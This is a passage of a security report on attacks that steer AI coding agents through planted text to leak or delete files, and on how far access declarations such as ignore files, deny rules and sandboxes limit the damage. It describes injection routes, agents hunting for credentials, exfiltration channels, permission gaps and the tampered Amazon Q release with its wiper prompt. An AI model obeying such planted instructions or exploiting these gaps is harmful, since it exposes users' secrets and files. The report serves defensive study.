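# Attacks that make AI coding agents leak or delete files: the cases of 2025 and 2026, and how far access declarations would help

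## Coding agents, their access to files, and how text can steer them

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on software by reading and writing files, running commands and calling other tools. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. An agent normally has the same access rights as the person who starts it, which on a developer's computer often include access to source code, passwords and the keys to cloud accounts. In 2025 and 2026, attackers and security researchers got agents to send private files to strangers or delete them, often by planting text where an agent would read it. One proposal for limiting the damage is an access declaration, a machine-readable statement of which files, commands, tools or network addresses an agent may use.

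The problem is about as old as coding agents. Assistants from 2020 to 2022 completed the line a programmer was typing, and the chat assistants that followed answered questions about code. A bad suggestion from either kind did nothing until a person ran it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, date the tools that act by themselves from 2024.

### The agent loop and the user's rights

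A language model only produces text, and the agent program around it turns some of that text into actions. The program sends the model the developer's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as tools for opening files and running commands. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model replies with an answer instead of a tool request.

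Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent may run the test, read the error message, open the file named in it, look up a library's documentation, edit the file and run the test again. By the end, the model has read the developer's one-sentence request and several pages of text written by other people or programs.

The agent does all this under the developer's own account. Like a text editor the developer opened, it can read any file the developer can, whether or not the task calls for it. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in test projects, and the agents searched the disk for cloud credentials and login keys, so the attacker didn't need to know where they were. One agent started by searching the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory without further direction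 because the full search was slow.

Coding agents can also access data outside the developer's computer, because developers give them access to online accounts. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work, can lead an agent to use the developer's permissions to access sensitive data. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent is already logged in.

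### Approval prompts and automatic modes

The usual check on a model's request is an approval prompt, which shows the user the command and waits for them to accept it before the program runs it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original default was to ask for approval of every file write and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away.

Claude Code now has several modes, which differ in what the model can do without the user's approval. In Manual mode, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Reading a file is not among these actions. Accept-edits mode lets the model change or delete files in the working directory without a prompt. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, and bypass mode skips nearly every check. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews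 actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to stem from hostile text. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code, though Anthropic warns in its documentation that this mode "does not guarantee safety".

Anthropic made the change because people had largely stopped reading the prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of them. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that people weren't reading. Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid professional testers by showing each of them one prompt with a plainly dangerous command during a session. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about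 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a borrowed environment where they had little to lose, so people may do better on their own machines. These conditions don't explain the decline over a session as easily. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, so many users see no prompts at all.

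Approval determines only whether an action goes ahead. Once the action is running, a sandbox, an environment with limits enforced by the operating system, restricts which files and network addresses it can reach.

### Why models do not separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as material for its task but obeys as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into giving an answer that its maker forbids. The distinction matters to developers because they may dismiss jailbreaking as the model maker's embarrassment, but they are the victims when prompt injection targets a coding agent.

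The comparison with SQL injection also shows why the problem has lasted. SQL is a language for querying databases, and attackers used to break into websites by typing SQL commands into form fields. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never executes the entry. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates commands from data.

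Developers label each part of the text a model reads to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train models to give tool results the least authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined what happens to the labels inside models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that the label left. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85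 percent as reasoning, and 83 percent with every label removed. When the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words, the same passages scored 85 percent as reasoning and 2 percent as user text, so the way they sounded had outweighed the label.

The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so researchers cannot apply it directly to the closed models inside most commercial agents. Still, it may explain why current models refuse many familiar attacks but fail to resist new ones. A model can resist an attack because it identifies the passage as coming from a web page, or because the passage resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues argue that current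 defences rely mostly on resemblance, which an attacker can get around by changing the wording.

Researchers and companies disagree about how well better training can protect against prompt injection. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate it. He would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that someone with fewer privileges can persuade to misuse its access. Anthropic is more hopeful. In an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted attacks on three of its newest models in auto mode succeeded. Simon Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that. He doubts, for example, that any version of auto mode could catch a software package whose setup guide includes a routine-looking download step, where the download itself steals the data.

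That example is a good reason not to rely only on the model's judgement. The request looks like many legitimate ones, and the harm depends on which files the downloaded program can open and where it can send them.

### What theft and deletion each require

An attacker can steal files through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Such theft is called exfiltration, which means sending data from a machine or account to someone not entitled to it.

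His example was GitHub's official MCP server, which by itself supplied everything the theft required. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. GitHub's server could read public issues, which are untrusted content because anyone can file them. It could also read the user's private repositories, and it could leak private data through the pull requests it opened, which are proposals to change a project's code.

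A coding agent with default access to a laptop often meets all three conditions before anyone installs anything else. Removing any one of them stops the theft, and Willison generally considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest to remove. But that ability is easy to underestimate, because even a tool that only loads an image from a web address can send data out in the address.

An attacker needs less to delete files than to leak them. Untrusted text and write access are enough, because the attacker does not need to learn what a file contains or receive anything back.

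Willison's three conditions were never meant to cover deletion, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. He was responding to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule that builds on his conditions. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without human supervision may have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes deletion. But Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe. In a later update, in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison objected that this combination can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the access property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can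 change only things that do not matter, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta then replaced the word "safe" with "lower risk".

For a developer's laptop, the disagreement makes little difference, because the project folder itself matters and an agent that can write there can usually empty it. Theft and deletion do need different defences, though. Cutting off the network prevents most theft but makes deletion no harder. Backups allow deleted files to be restored, but they can't undo the theft of a key.

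### Five threat classes

The public cases sort into five threat classes. Four of them follow the route by which the steering text arrived.

In the first class, the attacker works through the agent's own program or command line, either by tampering with a release of the agent or by having malware start an installed agent with the attacker's instructions. The second class covers files already in the folder where the agent works, such as source code, settings and, most importantly, instruction files. Instruction files are text files, such as AGENTS.md, that an agent reads as standing guidance for a project. The third class is content that the agent fetches during a task, such as a web page, an issue or an error report. The fourth is installed add-ons: MCP servers, plugins, and skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent how to do a task.

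The fifth class covers cases where the agent runs unattended in a build pipeline, the automated service that tests and publishes software whenever someone changes it. This class takes precedence over the other four, so an issue with planted text that would count as fetched content on a laptop counts as a pipeline case when an agent reads it in a pipeline. Nobody is present there to refuse a command, so safety depends on what the owner permitted in advance. The agent may also hold credentials for publishing software to other people. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start unattended runs in Manual mode and deny any action that would need approval, unless the owner has already allowed it or chosen another mode.

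Each attack is classed by the route it takes to the agent. A malicious instruction in a stranger's issue belongs with fetched content even if an MCP server passes it on unchanged, but one planted in the server's own description of its tools belongs with add-ons. The same rule covers attacks that never steer the model. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned project configuration file run code before the developer saw the dialog asking whether to trust the folder, and this attack belongs with project files. If an agent deletes the wrong folder through its own mistake, there is no attacker, so the case falls outside the five classes.

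In May 2026, Google published a different grouping in *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), which divides the files around a coding agent by what they do. Some execute, such as project automation that runs commands when a developer opens a folder. Others instruct the agent, connect it to tools and outside services, or extend the editor with third-party code. The scheme suits a file scanner, and Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra apply it with VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. It has a gap when used to sort incidents, because it has no group for web pages or bug reports, which are not files in the developer's environment. A single downloaded project can also contain files from several of the groups.

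Maloyan and Namiot classify each attack along three dimensions. The delivery vector may be direct (through the user's own input), indirect (through outside content) or protocol-level (for example, through MCP). The modality may be plain text, the meaning of code, or images and sound. Propagation may be single-shot, persistent or self-spreading. They note that one attack can fall under several headings because the scheme describes an attack's components, which makes it more useful for analysing a case than for counting cases. They also assume that the attacker cannot alter the agent's built-in instructions or reach the user's machine except through the agent, so their threat model excludes tampered releases and malware that starts an agent.

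| Threat class | Nearest group in Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra | Nearest delivery vector in Maloyan and Namiot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own program or command line | Extends, if the agent is an editor extension | None; outside their threat model |
| Project files | Executes, instructs, connects | Indirect, through repositories and documentation |
| Content fetched during a task | None | Indirect, through web content and issues |
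| Installed add-ons | Extends; instructs for skills; connects for MCP servers | Protocol-level, for MCP servers |
| Unattended build pipeline | None | None |

The closest match to the middle three classes is Liu and colleagues' division into workspace files, artifacts that developers share with one another, and connected services. They count a rule file downloaded from a stranger as a shared artifact, but under the rule by route it is a project file once it is in the project.

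### Three grades of evidence

In an attack on real users, an attacker acts against people or systems outside a test, whether or not harm follows. In a demonstration, researchers show an attack on a released product, with no known victim. In a laboratory test, researchers repeat many attacks under controlled conditions and count how often they work.

One incident can provide more than one grade of evidence. Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) reports that the security company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder in October 2026. The file told a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not determine how the file had got there. In its later tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. The customer's file is evidence of an attack on a real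 user that did no harm, while the tests are a demonstration. The tests make it likely that the original attack could have worked, but they don't show who planted the file or how many other people received one.

Attacks on real users are the best evidence that criminals find a method worth their time, but they are often poor evidence of anything else. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe an automation file, disguised as part of a coding challenge, that someone first submitted to VirusTotal on 19 March 2026. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to a threat actor it already tracked. This is strong evidence of intent, but it doesn't show whether anyone lost data. The same article describes a skill file that contained instructions to steal credentials and had gone undetected for nearly two months. Google had little direct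 intelligence on that file. Samples in a scanner's collection may come from attackers, researchers or curious students, so without a link to an attacker or a victim, this one shows only that such a file exists.

A demonstration can trace an attack step by step, which incident reports seldom do. It shows that the attack worked at least once against a particular version of a product with particular settings. The maker has often fixed the flaw by the time the demonstration is published, so the finding describes a past weakness, though the same kind may return. Readers still don't know how often the attack would succeed, because researchers publish the attempt that worked.

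Estimates of how often planted text steers coding agents come from laboratory tests. Liu and colleagues placed 314 different planted instructions in rule files, gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot normal work on five real codebases, and recorded the commands that the agents ran. Counting commands is sounder than counting alarming sentences in the agents' output. But the results cover only those attacks and the product versions tested, whose models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025 and since replaced. Tests against newer models also have limits. Anthropic reports how often its classifier missed a set of attacks built to defeat it, but cautions against reading that number as the miss rate in ordinary use.

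In their survey, Maloyan and Namiot warn that published attacks may be a biased sample, since capable attackers' successes may never become public, and that benchmarks may fall short of what a motivated attacker would try. Their totals are also inconsistent, with 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the introduction. They did not independently replicate the success rates they cite, so a rate that appears in both the survey and the original study counts as one piece of evidence, and the original is the better source.

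## Access declarations and what makes them binding

An access declaration states what an agent may use. It can be a list of files to ignore, rules in the agent's settings, or limits for the operating system to apply. Data theft requires both access to private data and a way to send it out, and a declaration can remove either one. It can also forbid some deletions.

How well a declaration protects files depends on what applies it. An advisory declaration works only if the model or tool follows it. With an enforced declaration, a program outside the model blocks the forbidden action. This may be the agent program, which checks the model's requests but may not detect what a running script does, or the operating system, which checks every file that a confined process opens. A ban on reading a password file can have almost the same wording in all three forms.

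### Declarations that rely on cooperation

The best-known advisory declaration is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone. It dates from 1994, and nothing prevents a visitor from ignoring it. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar file, agent-permissions.json, for agents that click buttons and fill in forms. Each rule allows or forbids an action on specified page elements, and can also set a rate limit or require a person's confirmation. Site owners can add guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending users direct messages, for behaviour that isn't tied to a single page element.

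The proposal deliberately leaves out enforcement. Marro and colleagues argue that many small sites could not afford strong enforcement, and that the format will stay simpler and more stable if it covers only permissions. They expect many agents to comply, since websites have less reason to block an agent that follows their rules. The record of robots.txt partly supports this. The major search engines follow it, but scrapers built to collect as much data as possible often don't.

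Prompt injection of a coding agent is a harder case, because the model is acting on an attacker's text and may ignore the declaration even if the agent's maker and user both want it respected. A check in the program can still control what the agent does. Marro and colleagues wrote a software library that lets an agent's browser compare each action with the manifest before carrying it out. For agents that use it this way, the element rules are binding, but the plain-language guidelines remain advice to the model. Marro and colleagues also tell developers to treat the manifest as untrusted input, because a hostile website could use those guidelines for prompt injection.

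A coding agent's instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, are advice of the same kind. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in CLAUDE.md shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)*, which is still under review and not yet guidance, relies on these files more. It proposes rules for open-source projects, such as a ban on publishing anything without a named person's approval. It argues that telling the agent not to post stops it from posting, while telling a person to review its work does not.

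That may be good enough for the draft's purpose of keeping well-meaning projects within copyright and transparency rules. It's too strong as a claim about security, because a planted instruction can compete with the project's own. The draft is more convincing about what written guidance cannot do. An agent that writes "no third party material" in a commit message has not checked anything, even though the record looks careful. The Apache Software Foundation therefore advises projects to delete any rule they won't enforce. The advice applies to access rules too, because a team that believes a sentence in AGENTS.md protects its passwords has less reason to move them elsewhere.

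Written guidance has one advantage over the stricter forms in that it can express a rule like "a named person approves every release", which no list of file names can.

### Ignore files

An ignore file lists the files and folders that an agent should leave alone. The idea and the syntax come from .gitignore, which tells the version control program Git which files not to track. JetBrains uses one called .aiignore for its coding agent Junie. API Evangelist's *aiignore* describes .aiignore as advice to the tool, "a guardrail, not a permission system".

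Some ignore files are binding within one program. *Ignoring files* explains that the file tools in Docker's agent leave files matching .agentsignore out of folder listings and searches, and refuse to read, write or edit them. The tools work out where a path leads before comparing it with the list, so a link or a different spelling does not get around it. They also hide the ignore file itself once it contains an active pattern because, according to an earlier version of Docker's page, the list would show what to look for.

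Docker also warns that .agentsignore "is not a sandbox". An agent with a shell tool can still print an ignored file, because shell commands don't go through the file tools. Docker automatically derives permission rules from the list, but calls them best-effort because they compare text as the model wrote it. For a real boundary, Docker recommends restricting the shell or running the agent in a sandbox.

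Cursor's *Ignore files* describes the same gap in .cursorignore. Cursor blocks its agent from opening ignored files, but terminal commands and MCP tools run outside those controls and may still read them. When a user reported the problem on Cursor's forum, in *cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions*, the reply called it a known limitation. It advised users to keep approval prompts on for every terminal command and, in projects with sensitive data, not to pre-approve commands that print files. This protection depends on people reading the prompts, which Anthropic's test with paid testers suggests they do badly. The reply added that ideally the model would not try to read ignored files through the terminal, but if Cursor relied on that, the ban would be only advisory for terminal commands.

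Each product looks for its own file name. *Agent Ignore Files*, an online guide, lists five names in use and warns that a developer who switches from Cursor to Claude Code loses the protection of .cursorignore. The guide also describes a community proposal for one shared file, .agentignore, which was still only a proposal when the guide's links were last checked in December 2025. The proposed name differs by one letter from Docker's .agentsignore, so a typing error could leave a project unprotected.

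Claude Code has no ignore file, so a file named .claudeignore has no effect. Anthropic tells users to move that file's entries into deny rules. The guide's example for Claude Code does use deny rules, but it lists bare file names, and in Anthropic's documented format a bare entry names a tool. Claude Code would presumably treat the password file's name as a tool name and leave the file itself readable.

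### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code's settings have three kinds of rules. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without approval, an ask rule makes it stop for approval, and a deny rule blocks the action. A rule may cover a whole tool or only some uses of it, such as reading a certain folder or running a certain command. Anthropic says these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model".

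The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The same order applies across settings files, so a project cannot allow what the user has denied. An organisation can add managed settings that users cannot override. However, an installed extension of the type Anthropic calls a mod can approve an action that a deny rule blocks, unless the computer has managed settings or the user is logged in with a team or enterprise account.

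A Claude Code rule about a file covers more than Docker's ignore file does. Claude Code applies the rule to its built-in file tools and to shell commands that it recognises as reading a named file. It doesn't apply the rule to a command that searches a whole folder without naming the file, or to a script that opens the file.

Rules about commands are weaker because Claude Code compares them with the text of the command. A deny rule may not match if the same program is started in a different form, so Anthropic cautions that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Anthropic also says that rules that try to limit a download command to one website are fragile, since the same request can be written in many ways.

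Large projects can maintain such rules centrally. *AI Coding Agent Tooling (fx agents)* documents a setup program for developers of Fuchsia, Google's open-source operating system. A developer chooses one of four profiles, from read-only to full access, and the program writes the matching rules into the agent's settings. Under the default profile, the agent may edit files and commit changes locally but must ask before publishing anything. Every profile, including full access, forbids a short list of destructive commands. All profiles except full access also require approval for tools that run other commands in batches, presumably because allowing such a tool would also allow any command passed to it.

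A team that uses several agents has to write its access rules separately for each one. *agent-perms*, an open-source project, proposes a single file, .agents/permissions.json, and software that translates it into each agent's own format. The rules are binding only if the agent enforces the translated version. The translation for Claude Code loses nothing. Crush, another agent, has only a list of allowed tools, so its translation drops all deny rules and all rules about particular files or commands. The project's own example allows reading in general but forbids reading the secrets file, and only the general permission would survive the translation for Crush.

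### Limits set by the operating system

The sandbox in Claude Code works below the level of these rules. It uses security features of macOS and Linux to confine shell commands and every program they start, so a script that opens a file itself is subject to the same limits as a simple command. By default, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, confined commands may write only in the folder where the agent is working but may read almost the whole computer. Anyone who wants to stop them from reading a login key has to add a rule for it.

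A separate program restricts network access to approved domains. It checks only the domain name and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let an attacker exfiltrate data, since the attacker can have an account there too.

The sandbox doesn't cover the agent's built-in file tools, which follow the permission rules instead. The University of Vermont's guide for staff and students, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything.

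The sandbox can also be off without the user intending it. If it cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside with the user's approval. An organisation that relies on the sandbox needs to turn off both behaviours, which Anthropic provides settings for.

### One declaration at three levels

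Suppose a developer keeps a project in the home folder. The project contains a source file and a settings file with a database password. Elsewhere in the home folder is the developer's private key for logging in to servers. The developer wants Claude Code to read the source file, but not the password or the key.

The developer could put this in CLAUDE.md. The model would probably follow the instruction during ordinary work, but nothing would block access to either file, so an attacker would only need to get the model to ignore the instruction.

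Two deny rules, one for each file, would block Claude Code's built-in file tools from accessing them, along with any shell commands it recognises as reading them. A script could still open the files, even one that isn't malicious. For example, the project's own tests might load the database password and print it in an error message, which the agent would then read. With Docker's agent, an ignore file in the project would protect less. Its patterns apply only within the folder that holds it, so it could cover the password file but not a key elsewhere in the home folder.

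Anthropic's sandbox documentation gives an example that closes the whole home folder to reading and reopens the project. This protects the key and any forgotten credentials in the home folder from scripts, but the password file remains readable because it is inside the reopened project. Adding it to the closed paths would not help, because in the May 2026 documentation a reopened path takes precedence over a closed one. The developer could instead close only the two files by name, which protects both from scripts but leaves forgotten credentials readable.

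The deny rules and the sandbox work best together. Claude Code adds the paths in its file rules to the sandbox's list, so the two deny rules cover both the file tools and the scripts when the sandbox is on and no folders have been reopened.

| Attempted access | Sentence in CLAUDE.md | Two deny rules, sandbox off | Sandbox alone, home folder closed and project reopened | Two deny rules, sandbox on |
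|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source file, by either route | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Password file, by a built-in file tool | Up to the model | Refused | Not covered | Refused |
| Password file, by a script | Up to the model | Not covered | Allowed | Blocked |
| Login key, by a built-in file tool | Up to the model | Refused | Not covered | Refused |
| Login key, by a script | Up to the model | Not covered | Blocked | Blocked |

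The table covers reading, and the results for deletion are different. The sandbox's default limit on writing already prevents a shell command from deleting the key, but it doesn't protect the two project files, which are in the folder where the agent may write. A rule could protect the password file without interfering with the agent's work. The source file is harder to protect, because an agent that may edit a file can also empty it. File permissions don't distinguish good edits from destructive ones, so the source file needs a backup.

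### Declarations that restrict and declarations that grant

Deny rules and ignore files restrict what an agent can do, while allow rules give it permissions, usually to act without asking. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly distinguish Claude Code's allow and ask rules, which determine when the agent asks, from its deny rules, which block the action.

The difference between allow and deny rules matters most when the declaration comes with someone else's project. A deny rule from a stranger can get in the way of the work, but it gives the agent no new powers. But an attacker can plant an instruction in the project that tells the agent to run a command, and add an allow rule that removes the approval prompt for that command.

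Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules at once, because they only restrict. It holds back the project's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that asks whether to trust the folder and lists the permissions the folder would grant. Unattended runs never show this dialog, and Anthropic's documentation describes a warning about skipped allow rules in folders that nobody has trusted. The dialog keeps a project's allow rules from taking effect silently, but the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the list.

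Skills can pre-approve tools, which project settings cannot do. A skill's main file may include a field called allowed-tools. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the common standard for skills, defines this field as a list of "pre-approved tools the skill may use", although the name suggests a limit. It marks the field experimental and notes that support may vary between agents. Willison (2025) called the standard "quite heavily under-specified" when it came out, citing this field as one example.

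Agents have since interpreted the field in several ways:

- In Claude Code, it is a grant. The listed tools run without approval until the user's next message, and all other tools remain available under the usual rules. A separate field, disallowed-tools, removes tools, as Anthropic's documentation from June 2026 shows.
- Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on the same software, used to ignore the field, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026. By November, Anthropic documented it as a grant there too.
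- Mistral's coding agent Vibe reads the field but doesn't enforce it. Mistral's *Skills* warns that allowed-tools "doesn't restrict anything" and tells users to limit the agent's own tools and permissions instead.
- In Docker's agent, it can be a real limit. When a skill runs in a separate session of its own, Docker restricts that session to those of the parent's tools that match the list. The same holds for skills fetched from GitHub, where Docker lets the field narrow the inherited tools.

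An author who lists only a file-reading tool may therefore believe the skill can only read files. That could be true in Docker's separate sessions. In Claude Code, the skill can still use every other tool, subject to permission, and in Vibe the list has no effect.

The grant in Claude Code also bypasses the trust dialog. Anthropic states that a project skill's allowed-tools field takes effect even in an unattended run in a folder the user has never trusted, and that a skill "can grant itself broad tool access". It advises users to review this field before they run Claude Code in a repository. Organisations can set Claude Code to ignore the field. It's odd that Claude Code withholds a project's allow rules until the user trusts the folder but honours a similar grant in the project's skills. Since Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, a user's deny rule should still override the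 skill's grant.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the standard. A skill declares some of the actions available to an agent through its description and optional fields, but the standard does not require the declaration to be complete or the agent program to enforce it. The skill can therefore also take any undeclared action available to the agent, unless the particular program or a sandbox blocks it. A user who sandboxes a skill also cannot tell whether the limits are right for it, because the skill did not have to declare what it needs.

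For comparison, Li and colleagues describe ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024. Each plugin's manifest listed its operations, and the model could call only those. The plugin's code ran on its provider's servers, so it had no direct access to the user's files. MCP servers fall in between. They describe their tools in a structured form, but Li and colleagues judge that enforcing the description depends on the agent program behaving correctly.

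MCP also has tool annotations, which are short labels such as a hint that a tool only reads data. They are claims by the server's author and do not limit what the tool can do. An agent program that skips the approval prompt for tools labelled read-only is treating the label as permission, so a dishonest server can avoid the prompt by mislabelling its tools.

### Four questions for each case

Whether an access declaration would have limited the harm in a real case depends on four questions.

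An access rule can name a login key in advance because the key is stored in a known location. But some harmful actions, such as a download during installation or an edit that empties a file, look the same as useful ones, and a rule broad enough to stop them would also stop ordinary work.

An attacker can more easily change a declaration in a project they wrote than one in the user's own settings. A project can sometimes also weaken an existing limit. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation from May 2026, Claude Code combines the paths from all settings files, and a managed setting makes it ignore paths that users and projects reopen. Without that setting, a project's settings file could reopen a folder that the user had closed. An agent with write access may also be able to edit its own settings. Claude Code normally asks before changing the folder that holds them, but its bypass mode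 skips that prompt.

An access declaration is binding only if the program that touches the file applies it. If only the agent's file tools apply an ignore file, a script can still open the files it lists. Similarly, a sandbox around the shell doesn't restrict the file tools. An attacker's own program, started without the agent, may not read the declaration at all.

No sensible access declaration would block data that the task itself needs. For example, an agent that repairs a database connection may need the database password. A declaration can then help only at a later step, by limiting where the agent may send data or by requiring a person's approval for certain actions.

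## Tampered agent releases and malware that calls an installed agent

An access declaration normally relies on the agent program being the one its maker released and on the user having started it. In the first threat class, one of these conditions fails because someone has tampered with the release or malware has started the agent.

The steering text then reaches the model with the authority of the product or the user. For example, a prompt that malware passes to an agent's command line arrives as the user's request rather than as a less trusted tool result. Strictly, this isn't prompt injection, although the press often used that term for the cases below. The model can still refuse if the task looks harmful, but it can't tell that the request came from the wrong source.

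The section on project files covers malware that plants instruction files for an agent to read later. The section on build pipelines covers the altered release of Cline, another coding agent, because that attack began with an agent running in a pipeline.

### The Amazon Q release of July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), available as a VS Code extension and as a terminal agent. AWS develops the extension in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can open a pull request.

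The attacker got in through CodeBuild, AWS's service for building and testing software. CodeBuild automatically ran code from strangers' pull requests in an environment that held an access token for the repository. The attacker extracted the token from that environment (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had inappropriately broad rights, which let the attacker commit code to the repository.

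Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public GitHub records to reconstruct what followed. On the evening of 13 July (UTC), the attacker committed a file containing the malicious prompt. Twenty minutes later, a change to the packaging script pulled that file into the finished extension. AWS released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July. When a user opened the editor, the added code was supposed to start Amazon's separate Q terminal agent with its approval prompts off and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) also describes this call to the terminal agent.

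AWS developers removed the packaging change late on 18 July and released version 1.85.0 about four and a half hours later. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* made the attack public on 23 July.

Some press reports date the repair later than GitHub's timestamps, which are better evidence. Toulas (2025) reports in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* that security researchers alerted AWS on 23 July and the clean version came out the next day. The timestamps show that version 1.84.0 was the newest release for about 31 hours, less than the two days Fortune (2025) reported. They also suggest that somebody at AWS had noticed the bad code five days before the story broke, especially since three people reviewed its removal, which Zenity Labs found unusual for that project.

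It is unclear how many people received the tampered release. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs, but that total includes every install since the extension first appeared in Microsoft's marketplace.

The attacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and had deliberately made the wiper defective. They also claimed to have received administrator credentials after submitting a pull request from an account with no history in the project. This roughly fits AWS's explanation, since a pull request could start a build. But Zenity Labs could not find a pull request under that account name from late June, when the attacker said it was submitted. Zenity also could not determine how the packaging change reached the main branch.

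### Whether the deletion instruction ran

AWS changed its public description of the incident over two days. Its first bulletin, on 23 July, described an attempted code modification. By 25 July, AWS had confirmed that it had distributed the malicious code to users, but said a syntax error had kept the code from executing. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* contrasts this with AWS's initial statement that the code had not affected end users.

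Others said that the code did run. The security company Wiz writes in *CodeBreach* that it executed on users' machines but failed because of a typo. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) mentions unnamed users who claimed that the prompt had been triggered on their systems without visible damage.

Distinguishing the added code from the agent it was meant to start resolves most of this disagreement. NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that the added code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error kept it from successfully calling the terminal agent. Wiz is therefore right that the attacker's code ran on users' machines, and AWS is right that the deletion never started. The claim that the prompt itself took effect is harder to reconcile with the syntax error, and little evidence supports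 it.

On the day of the 404 Media story, Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, asked how AWS could know that no customer had lost anything, since the prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's own machine, where AWS could not see them. AWS's later answer doesn't depend on inspecting customers' machines, because a malformed call in the released file should fail on every machine. But customers were safe because of the attacker's mistake or choice. Someone with the same access could have shipped ordinary deletion commands that needed no agent.

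AWS revoked the token, removed version 1.84.0 from distribution and told users to uninstall it. It also made tokens harder to extract from CodeBuild's memory. It warned that code in a build can access whatever the build environment can access, and strongly advised projects not to build strangers' pull requests automatically.

### The Nx packages of August 2025

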